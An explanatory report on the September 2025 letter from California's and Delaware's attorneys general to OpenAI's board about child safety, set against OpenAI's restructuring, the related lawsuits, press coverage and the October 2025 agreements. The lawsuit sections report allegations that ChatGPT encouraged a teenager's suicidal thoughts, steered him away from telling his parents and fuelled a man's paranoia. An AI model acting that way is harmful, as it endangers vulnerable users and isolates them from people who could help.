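# The September 2025 letter from the California and Delaware attorneys general to OpenAI on child safety and its restructuring

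## Why did two state attorneys general have a say in OpenAI's restructuring, and what prompted them to write?

On 5 September 2025 Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, wrote to the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. They wrote about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that both followed long conversations with ChatGPT. At the time both officials were reviewing OpenAI's plan to reorganise itself, and either could have gone to court to oppose it. They had a say because a charity controls OpenAI. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and ordinarily has no say in how a technology company arranges its shares.

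### OpenAI's structure and the two restructuring plans

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. Its charitable mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As a charity, the nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million.

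OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta dated 15 May, explained that the company needed more computing power than donations could pay for. GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. To raise more money, the board created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit in 2019. Investors could receive profits up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the arm, and investors had to accept that the mission came before profit and that OpenAI might never make any. Microsoft invested billions of dollars under this arrangement without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board.

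In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The aim was again to raise money. The capped arrangement did not offer investors anything like ordinary shares. OpenAI told Bonta that many had declined to invest because of it, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a near-term change of structure.

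On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees urged Bonta and Jennings to stop the plan. Much of their argument was about enforcement. While the nonprofit is in charge, its directors owe the public a duty that an attorney general can enforce. In a PBC only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public purpose, and they have an obvious reason to favour profit. The signatories therefore argued that the plan would put the development of AGI beyond the reach of both attorneys general, however much the nonprofit's shares were worth.

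On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC in which investors held ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would control it. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, and its consent would be required to sell the company or change its mission. OpenAI completed this revised plan, the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. OpenAI attributed the change to deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and "engagement" with both attorneys general. Jennings's office used the phrase "engagement and prompting" in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On either account, the two officials had helped to change OpenAI's plans months before they wrote about ChatGPT's safety.

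Under the May plan, a charity would control a PBC. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the public benefit, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the financial interests of shareholders, whereas the capped-profit arm had put the mission first. Nobody had yet settled how much weight shareholders' interests should get in deciding whether a product was safe enough to release. Bonta and Jennings were still negotiating over the plan when they wrote in September.

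### The attorneys general's powers

State law makes the attorney general responsible for holding a charity's directors to account, because a charity has no shareholders to sue them and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations, and the Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In California, the attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, under a statute that begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and had already reported its 2019 restructuring to the California office.

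Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI intended to convert but before the company announced its plan in December. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, and coordinated its work with Bonta's. She concentrated on whether OpenAI's safety mission would take priority over the PBC's financial interests, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether the nonprofit would be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to the technology. None of these questions was specifically about children or chatbots, but evidence that a product was hurting people was clearly relevant to the first.

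The two attorneys general could go to court and argue that the plan would harm the charity or betray its purpose, and a judge would then have decided. News reports often described the officials as having to approve the plan. The Associated Press article that WHYY published as *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, for example, had OpenAI "seeking the officials' approval". This approval was a decision not to object, rather than a licence they could grant or withhold. Jennings recorded hers on 28 October 2025 in a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta had given a similar undertaking, with conditions, in a memorandum of understanding the day before.

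The attorneys general still had a good deal of leverage. Investors had made their funding conditional on a prompt restructuring, so a long lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if the company won.

Bonta's legal position was probably weaker than Jennings's, since OpenAI is not a California corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about how a corporation governs itself. The April petitioners maintained that the doctrine did not prevent Bonta from acting. OpenAI chose not to argue that point or the wider question of how far his authority reached, and cited its "productive cooperation" with both offices. Bonta and Jennings publicly expressed no doubt about their authority. Their September letter stated that the recapitalization "is subject to review", as quoted in *Too Much Chatter*, a law-firm commentary (Singer,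 Stempson and colleagues, 2025).

### The summer of 2025

In mid-August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal policy document at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. According to Quartz, Meta said that the examples in question were erroneous and that it had removed them.

On 25 August the Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025) sent a joint letter to the chief executives of the main AI companies. They wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" by what Reuters had found at Meta, and that some of the conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws. They reminded the companies of their legal obligations to children as consumers. They also said that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had moved too slowly, and that they did not intend to repeat the mistake. The letter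 proposed no specific enforcement action, according to NAAG, the attorneys general's national association, which sent it on their behalf.

Published counts of the signatories and recipients disagree. Werner (2025), in *California AG to AI Industry*, wrote that Bonta had joined 44 other attorneys general, which would make 45, but the signature pages list 44, from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, including both Bonta and Jennings. Quartz counted 13 companies, while Bonta's office counted 12 in *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*. The address block has 13 names, but 12 is the better figure because the attorneys general listed Luka separately from Replika, the companion chatbot it makes.

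OpenAI was one of the twelve companies, but none of the letter's examples involved ChatGPT. They were about Meta, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. The first lawsuit to blame ChatGPT for a suicide was filed the day after the letter.

### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against OpenAI. Character.AI had faced a similar suit since the previous autumn. The federal judge in Florida hearing that suit had let most of the claims proceed and had rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output.

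The Raines allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. According to their complaint, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts, drew him away from his family and several times discouraged him from telling his parents. They allege that OpenAI's own monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. They also allege that before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, it weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. Their legal claims are negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

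OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility for it. It said Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used ChatGPT. It also said he had sought information from other sources, including another AI service, and had got around ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and he had told it that people around him did not respond to his appeals. OpenAI added that using ChatGPT for self-harm violated its terms of use.

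The Raines agree with OpenAI that ChatGPT repeatedly advised their son to seek help. They dispute whether that advice was worth much, because they say ChatGPT continued the same conversations afterwards and sometimes gave him the opposite advice. The chat logs they filed are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to him, but whether its words caused his death and whether OpenAI is liable are questions for the court.

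The case has since been grouped with others. In November 2025, seven other plaintiffs with claims over ChatGPT asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts related lawsuits from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. After the hearing, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but Murphy listed 12 in the order and left out another because he had seen no proof of proper notice. He also paused all 12 until a trial judge was assigned, which barred new motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints.

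California's Judicial Council then centralised the cases in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs. The coordinated proceeding was still running in October 2026, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the group had filed four more suits and expected those suits to join the proceeding. These steps don't decide what part ChatGPT played in Adam Raine's death, and his parents' account remains an allegation.

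### The Connecticut case and the road to the letter

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. At the end of the month, The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoia, according to a summary by the radio station WJBC. In a further letter to AI companies that December, attorneys general gave Adams's age as 83 and wrote only that "recent reports" had implicated chatbots in this and other deaths (Attorneys General, 2025).

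The case led to two lawsuits. First County Bank, acting for Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court, where the suit is now part of the same coordinated proceeding as the Raines'. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one, and on 13 April 2026 he refused, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. Seeborg acknowledged that the two suits overlapped, but found that the law did not require him to defer to the state court. Courthouse News reported that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. Soelberg's estate can now pursue its claims, including that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn of its dangers, though Seeborg has not ruled that they are true.

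Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, in the first week of September, months before these court rulings. They had press reports, the Raines' complaint and the joint letter they had signed less than two weeks earlier. That letter relied on consumer and criminal law, which the other 42 attorneys general could also invoke. But Bonta and Jennings also supervised OpenAI as a charity whose mission was safe AI, and they were reviewing its restructuring, so they could ask its board a question that the others could not. They sent their own letter that Friday, citing both the California suicide and the Connecticut killings.

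## What did the letter say, and did it threaten to block the restructuring?

Bonta and Jennings addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and its chair, Bret Taylor. They wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed, asked for information and expected the company to act at once. In the passages that journalists and lawyers quoted, they did not set a deadline or make their decision on the recapitalization depend on any particular change to ChatGPT. Several news outlets nevertheless concluded that the two officials were threatening to block the plan, because the letter came while they were reviewing it.

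### What Bonta and Jennings wrote

The attorneys general said they were reviewing the restructuring plan in order to protect the nonprofit's mission and its beneficiaries, according to Singer and colleagues' summary. An AP report published by WHYY quotes them describing their aim as "ensuring rigorous and robust oversight of OpenAI's safety mission". They also noted that OpenAI's founding documents list the safe use of AI among its goals, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Much of the letter depends on that point, because if safety is one of the charity's purposes, the officials who supervise the charity can ask about it without first showing that the company broke a consumer law.

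The attorneys general recalled meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington earlier that week. They had told the lawyers that safety was "a non-negotiable priority, especially when it comes to children", according to a report by The Hill, which the blog Awesome Capital reposted as *States warn OpenAI of ‘serious concerns’ with chatbot* (2025).

The letter's evidence was two cases, both already public: the "heartbreaking death by suicide of one young Californian", who had talked at length with an OpenAI chatbot, and "a similarly disturbing murder-suicide in Connecticut". The attorneys general wrote that these reports of dangerous interactions with users, "particularly minors", had brought the difficulty of carrying out OpenAI's mission into "acute focus". They wrote that the Californian died after the conversations, but did not claim in that passage that the conversations caused his death. They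 were less cautious about ChatGPT's protections, writing that "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." At that point the Raines' complaint was ten days old and OpenAI had not yet answered it in court.

The attorneys general called the deaths "unacceptable" and wrote that they had "rightly shaken the American public's confidence in OpenAI and this industry". OpenAI and the industry therefore had to ensure "proactively and transparently" that they deployed AI safely. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission mandated this, and that it "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". They also argued, in a sentence that Singer and colleagues quoted, that OpenAI needed "adequate safety measures" to avoid harming humanity before it could benefit humanity. Meta and Google have no charitable mission for an attorney general to enforce, so the officials would have needed other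 laws to require the same of "the AI industry".

The Center Square reported that the officials' staff had asked about OpenAI's current safety precautions and governance, and that the officials expected immediate remedial action. A summary in Particle.news' *California, Delaware AGs Warn OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety for Youth* said they expected remedial steps where needed, a weaker demand because it leaves open how much OpenAI had to fix.

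These accounts give no deadline beyond the word "immediate." None mentions a date for OpenAI's answers, a feature it had to add or a test for whether ChatGPT had become safe enough. Bonta and Jennings wrote that OpenAI and the industry "are not where they need to be" on safety, but they did not say how to measure that. The staff's questions may have been more specific.

Bonta was more specific later that month. On 12 September he backed a California bill, AB 1064, on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human-like relationship with the user. The bill would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm, and would have let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike the September letter, it was detailed enough for lawyers to check a company's compliance clause by clause. In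 a 23 September interview with Bloomberg News, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Bonta said OpenAI should verify its users' ages and work out how Adam Raine's death had happened.

### The press release and "harm to children will not be tolerated"

The phrase "harm to children will not be tolerated" comes from the title of the press release in which the California Attorney General's office announced the letter on 5 September, *Attorney General Bonta to OpenAI: Harm to Children Will Not Be Tolerated*. The phrase does not appear in the body of the release, where the nearest wording is Bonta's statement that AI companies "must not hurt children". It is also absent from the passages of the letter that news outlets and lawyers quoted, where the closest equivalent is the "non-negotiable priority" of the Wilmington meeting. The phrase is therefore best attributed to Bonta's office, and not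 to him and Jennings jointly.

The phrase "Humanity includes children" comes from a statement by Bonta alone in the press release. He said he was "absolutely horrified" by the news of children harmed by AI, and he had expressed "extreme dismay" that week at OpenAI's approach to safety. He also said that OpenAI "purports" to build AI for the benefit of all humanity, a more sceptical verb than any in the quoted parts of the letter.

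The release and the joint letter both called on OpenAI to avoid harm, but in different words. In the release, Bonta said that OpenAI had to "get to not harming" before it could benefit anyone, and that one harmed child was one too many. Taken literally, this is a standard of no harm. The joint letter called for "adequate" safety measures, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably meet. Bonta seems to have accepted the difference, telling Bloomberg News that perfection was "impossible", though he maintained that Raine's death had been avoidable.

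The release was also narrower than the letter. Bonta's office presented the meeting and the letter as a response to reports about how OpenAI's products interact with children. It left out the Connecticut killings, which the letter also cited and in which the user was a 56-year-old man. Its later releases gave the same account. On 12 September it described the meeting as a discussion of children's interactions with OpenAI's products, and by 25 November it was saying the letter expressed concern over "inappropriate interactions with children", with no mention of deaths or the restructuring.

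### Warning or threat?

News outlets disagreed within hours about how serious the letter was. At 18:01 GMT, MLex, a regulatory news service, called it a "pointed warning" in a summary titled *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). An hour later, Miller (2025) wrote in another MLex article, *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn*, that the transition "could be in jeopardy". AP reported that the officials had "warned" OpenAI. Another report, excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI reorg at risk as Attorneys General push AI safety*, mentioned the risk to the plan in its headline.

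The strongest claim of a threat appeared in the Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users*. Its subheading said the attorneys general "threaten to block" the restructuring, and its opening paragraph said they had told OpenAI to improve safety "before they sign off". None of the sentences it quoted from the letter contains such a condition. Further down, the reporters drew their own, more careful inference that the intervention "suggests" the plan was under threat if OpenAI could not demonstrate improvements.

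There is a good case for the inference. Bonta and Jennings could sue to stop the recapitalization, and OpenAI's investors wanted it done quickly. In a single letter, they called safety non-negotiable, promised to enforce it and mentioned their continuing talks on the plan. Jennings's review already covered whether safety would come before the new company's financial interests, so bad answers about ChatGPT could have counted directly against the plan. OpenAI's directors would have been imprudent to treat child safety and the restructuring as separate matters. Bonta evidently saw a connection, since he noted in the September interview that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT, an incentive the article attributed to the pending review.

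The letter's wording suggests that it did not threaten to block the restructuring. The officials promised to enforce the safe deployment of AI, a duty they derived from the nonprofit's existing mission, and they could have tried to enforce it whether or not the recapitalization went ahead. Their sentence about the plan itself is cooperative in tone: as the "dialogue" continued, "we must work to accelerate and amplify safety". Bonta spoke more harshly in the press release, but even there he promised only that California was "paying very close attention" to OpenAI's safety policies. Singer and colleagues, commenting as lawyers two weeks later, mentioned no threat to block the plan.

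Part of the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding of the officials' powers. Bonta and Jennings were only deciding whether to go to court, but PYMNTS, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that both "must sign off on the plan for the deal to go through". If the deal had needed their signatures, any complaint they made during the review would look like a condition for signing. AP's "warned" is the most accurate verb, because they gave OpenAI reason to fear for its plan. The threat to block it was the Financial Times' interpretation, not something they wrote.

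### Errors in the coverage

Several reports were also wrong about who had died. MLex referred to the deaths of "several young people", and the Financial Times said the attorneys general were concerned about young people committing "suicide or murder". The letter cites one young person, the Californian. Both people who died in Connecticut were adults, so "teen deaths", in the plural, misdescribes the letter's evidence and hides that one of its two examples was about the safety of adults. In a legislative digest of 9 September, Clark (2025) placed the murder-suicide in Delaware instead of Connecticut, possibly because one of the letter's two signatories was from Delaware.

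The Financial Times also appears to have misquoted the letter as saying that the deaths had shaken the public's confidence "in the company". AP, The Hill, MLex and The Center Square all quote it as "in OpenAI and this industry". The longer wording fits the rest of the letter, in which Bonta and Jennings repeatedly criticised the industry along with OpenAI.

Other outlets confused the officials' roles. Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* attributed the joint passage about the "unacceptable" deaths to Bonta alone, and stated as fact the allegation by a teenager's parents that a chatbot had helped him kill himself. The Asia Business Daily's *California, Delaware Attorneys General Warn of ChatGPT Safety Risks* said the two officials were leading the restructuring, when they were scrutinising it. The Center Square first reported that Bonta was investigating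 OpenAI "after" the Raines blamed the company for their son's death. Its next paragraph made clear that the investigation was into the restructuring, which he had been examining for months before they sued.

MLex and Miller both described the plan as a transition to a for-profit company, which fitted the version OpenAI had abandoned in May better than the one under review. The Financial Times described the plan correctly. The officials were pressing a charity that was going to stay in charge, so they had less reason than in the previous winter to see the plan as an escape from their supervision.

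### First reactions

Taylor replied for OpenAI the same day, according to a later version of the AP story published by SHOOTonline (2025). The first reactions from outside the company mostly treated the letter as part of existing disputes.

Singer and colleagues saw the September letter as a continuation of the attorneys general's criticism of chatbots, repeating the concerns of the 25 August letter and adding further news reports of suicides. The officials seem to have intended the connection, since the file that Townhall embedded is labelled "FINAL With NAAG Letter", which indicates that they attached the earlier letter to their own.

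For campaigners against the restructuring, the main issue was who controlled OpenAI and its assets, and a safer ChatGPT could have left that unchanged. On 12 September the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to both attorneys general asking them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit business. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the group argued that OpenAI's combined enterprises had plainly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit held on paper. The Californian philanthropic, nonprofit and labour groups that PYMNTS mentioned were also pressing Bonta over charitable trust law.

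Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had already called on OpenAI to compensate the Raines, according to Townhall. He was reacting to the lawsuit, since the letter had not yet been sent, but his call shows that the pressure on OpenAI over the boy's death did not come only from Democrats such as Bonta and Jennings. Townhall, a conservative outlet, covered their letter without criticising it.

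One could object to using charity law to press for safer products, though nobody quoted in this early coverage did. Charity law obliges directors to pursue the charity's purpose, but it contains no standards for how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. Legislatures and product-liability courts normally set those standards. An official reviewing a company's restructuring may also be able to extract promises that no legislature has required, and only from that company.

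The letter implies that OpenAI took on the obligation itself by choosing to be a charity, writing safety into its founding documents and accepting donations on those terms. This argument is strong for questions about governance, such as who at OpenAI can stop an unsafe release, because it is the officials' job to supervise a charity's directors. It is weaker for specific features such as parental controls or age checks. A mission to benefit all of humanity gives directors a reason to consider such features, but it does not settle which ones they must adopt.

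## How did OpenAI respond, and what did the October 2025 agreements require for children?

OpenAI had already announced parental controls for ChatGPT when Bonta and Jennings sent their letter. It released the controls at the end of September and began building a system to estimate users' ages. A month later, both attorneys general ended their reviews after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. Only one condition mentions teenagers, in a single sentence that names no product feature. To protect children, the agreements rely mostly on general rules about who at OpenAI decides whether a product is safe.

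### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced the parental controls on 2 September, a week after the Raines sued and three days before the letter. It promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that within a month parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over. They could then set rules for how ChatGPT answered the child, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected "acute distress". For adults as well as children, OpenAI also planned to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's own tests.

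The letter cannot have prompted these plans. The lawsuit is a more likely cause, although OpenAI wrote that it had started work on family features earlier in the year. Bonta and Jennings may have raised the subject in Wilmington that week, but OpenAI is unlikely to have drawn up such a detailed plan in a day or two.

In a brief public reply on 5 September, Taylor said OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the attorneys general's concerns and called safety its highest priority, SHOOTonline reported. The statement as quoted contained no new measures.

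OpenAI announced its first new measure after the letter on 16 September. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described a planned system that would estimate whether a user was under 18 and, if so, switch them to a restricted version of ChatGPT that blocks graphic sexual content. If unsure, the system would treat the user as a minor, and adults could then prove their age. OpenAI wrote that it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflicted. It also promised parents a way to block ChatGPT at certain hours, and said it might involve the police if a teenager was in acute distress and it could not reach a parent.

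OpenAI released the controls on 29 September, within its own deadline. Parents could now also turn off voice mode and image generation, and keep their child's conversations out of model training. Linked teenage accounts automatically got less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. If the software detected possible self-harm, a small team of trained people would review the case and alert the parents if they saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had worked with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, including the two attorneys general, "to help inform our approach". This is the clearest public evidence that Bonta and Jennings influenced ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI did not say what they had suggested.

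The controls worked only if a teenager agreed to link accounts with a parent, and the teenager could later unlink them, though the parent would be notified. They did not help children whose parents didn't know about them. Age prediction was supposed to cover these children, but OpenAI expected to be working on it for months. The company also warned that users could deliberately get around the safeguards, as it later said Adam Raine had done.

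### Bonta's interview and the plan for erotica

By 23 September, before the controls were available, Bonta's tone was far softer than in his 5 September press release. He said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman and by what OpenAI had done since the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He had met that month with Altman and other executives, including Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Insurance Journal reported that Bonta thought the company was working quickly and had found Altman "authentically committed" to dealing with the problems.

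He was mostly judging measures that OpenAI had promised but not yet introduced. The company released the parental controls six days later, and age prediction was still a plan. He also still wanted OpenAI to verify its users' ages, while OpenAI planned mostly to estimate them.

In mid-October, with both reviews still open, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. This was compatible with OpenAI's September promises because minors would still get the restricted version, but it made the age checks, which OpenAI had not finished building, more important. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times on 28 October that the company had a history of ignoring risks and could not be trusted to introduce erotica safely, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The MOU, which Bonta's office had signed the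 day before, does not mention sexual content or age checks.

### The clause on teenagers

In paragraph 12 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. None of the other 27 paragraphs mentions young people.

Because OpenAI promised to "continue" taking measures to mitigate risks, its existing conduct is the starting point. In late October that conduct included the parental controls, so Bonta would have a good case if OpenAI scrapped them without replacing them. But OpenAI did not promise to keep those particular measures. It could replace the alerts to parents with something weaker and still truthfully say it was mitigating risks. Another death would not in itself prove a breach, because mitigating a risk only means reducing it.

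Other parts of the MOU are more exact. The nonprofit has one year to find a second director, in addition to the committee's chair, who is not on the PBC's board. The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. A judge could easily tell whether either deadline had been met. To enforce paragraph 12, a judge would first have to decide what counts as a measure and how much mitigation is enough, and the MOU contains no guidance on either question. Paragraph 12 also omits the word "adequate", which Bonta and Jennings had used in their September letter.

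Whatever Altman privately told Bonta in September about protecting teenagers is not enforceable through the MOU unless it is written there. Under paragraph 25, the MOU contains all the agreed terms, and no other understanding on the subject, "oral or otherwise", binds the parties.

Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object to its restructuring, and his agreement was conditional on the company having left out no material facts. If he found that OpenAI had hidden something material about ChatGPT's risks to children, he could argue that his promise no longer held. In 2026 the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, alleged that OpenAI had withheld important facts during the review. Its complaints included the handling of the nonprofit's assets and the independence of the board.

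Bonta gave up very little in return for this weak clause. In paragraph 28 he reserved all his rights, so he could still sue OpenAI under consumer law. The MOU has no effect on anyone else's lawsuit, including the Raines', and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his office's consent. The words "and others" extend the clause to children under 13 and to adults such as Soelberg and his mother.

Delaware's agreement has a matching clause on teenagers. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the April 2025 open letter, compared the two agreements point by point and matched California's paragraph 12 with paragraph 10 of Delaware's Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release listed eight commitments that Jennings had secured, none of them about teenagers. It also left out the regular meetings with OpenAI and the annual public report, both of which the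 campaign found in the Statement. Still, Jennings's office evidently did not consider the clause on teenagers one of its main achievements.

### Safety terms that could also protect children

The May plan left open how much weight directors should give shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Paragraph 8 of the MOU requires the PBC's certificate of incorporation to make directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. On all other issues, directors still balance shareholders' interests with the mission as usual.

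The second protection is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 9 gives it "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does about safety and security. This right is set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, which Bonta's office is entitled to see. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

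It is less certain that these powers extend to the kind of harm the Raines allege. The MOU does not define "safety and security", and the committee's authority comes partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by thezvi, quotes a warning from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI might classify matters such as deployment timelines and partnerships as ordinary business. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that a chatbot's answers to a suicidal teenager are not a safety issue. It could more plausibly argue that making a chatbot warmer or more talkative is a business decision, even though the Raines blame their son's death partly on such design choices. The committee could probably settle the matter by taking up such a case, because paragraph 8 expressly covers all its members'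 actions and decisions in that role.

Senior PBC staff must also be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has to provide timely information about its operations. The San Francisco Superior Court decides any dispute between the two sides over the MOU, and OpenAI has accepted its jurisdiction.

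### How these terms could stop a dangerous feature

Suppose OpenAI developed a voice companion for teenagers and found in its own tests that it discouraged lonely users from confiding in their parents. The PBC's managers could cancel it. If they wanted to go ahead and the matter reached the PBC's directors, the directors would have to consider the mission alone and could not weigh the harm against lost subscriptions.

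The Safety and Security Committee could stop the launch, or it could tell OpenAI to fix the companion first or offer it only to adults. If the PBC refused, the nonprofit could enforce the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the nonprofit's board could remove the PBC's directors. But the committee would first have to know about the problem. Kolter is entitled to see what the PBC's board sees, so test results that managers never sent to the board might not reach him unless the nonprofit asked for them.

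Bonta could not order OpenAI to cancel the launch, and he might not hear of it in time. OpenAI does not have to notify him of a new product for teenagers, although the nonprofit must give his office 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of California. If he found out, he could call OpenAI's executives to a meeting and, if that failed, go to court. A claim under paragraph 12 would probably fail, because OpenAI could point to its parental controls as proof that it was still taking measures. He would have a much better case under paragraph 8 if internal documents showed that the directors had approved the companion for the sake of revenue.

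Both attorneys general could also act against the nonprofit's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, because its members owe their duty to the charity. Such motives would be hard to prove, so the campaign wanted the officials to require written records of the committee's reasoning for important decisions.

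Parents could not enforce the MOU because they are not parties to it. They would have to sue as the Raines did, and by then a child would probably have been harmed.

The terms fit new products better than those already in use. By the time Adam Raine first opened ChatGPT, OpenAI had already released the model he used before his death, so it would have been too late to halt the release. For a product on the market, the committee would have to use its broader power to require "mitigation measures", which could reasonably include changing the product or switching off part of it.

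### Reactions to the agreements

In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritized safety and stayed in California. He promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Jennings claimed that the commitments would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission, and warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Her claim is a fair description of paragraph 8 but too strong for the company as a whole, because the mission takes priority over profit only on safety and security issues.

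Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had tried to stop the original plan, gave a more mixed verdict. It counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on that plan, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The campaign thought the nonprofit had lost a great deal of the control it had held since 2019.

The campaign's main worry was whether the nonprofit would use the powers it had kept. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors were largely supervising themselves. The committee's directors were part-time, and the campaign thought they needed full-time staff to oversee a company with thousands of employees. The campaign also worried that the nonprofit's financial stake could make the committee more reluctant to delay a profitable model. The nonprofit holds about 26% of the PBC and will receive more shares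 if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was furious that investors' profits were no longer capped, but thought the control provisions had "real teeth". He was one of the few commentators to mention paragraph 12, and said he would have hoped OpenAI was going to do what it required anyway.

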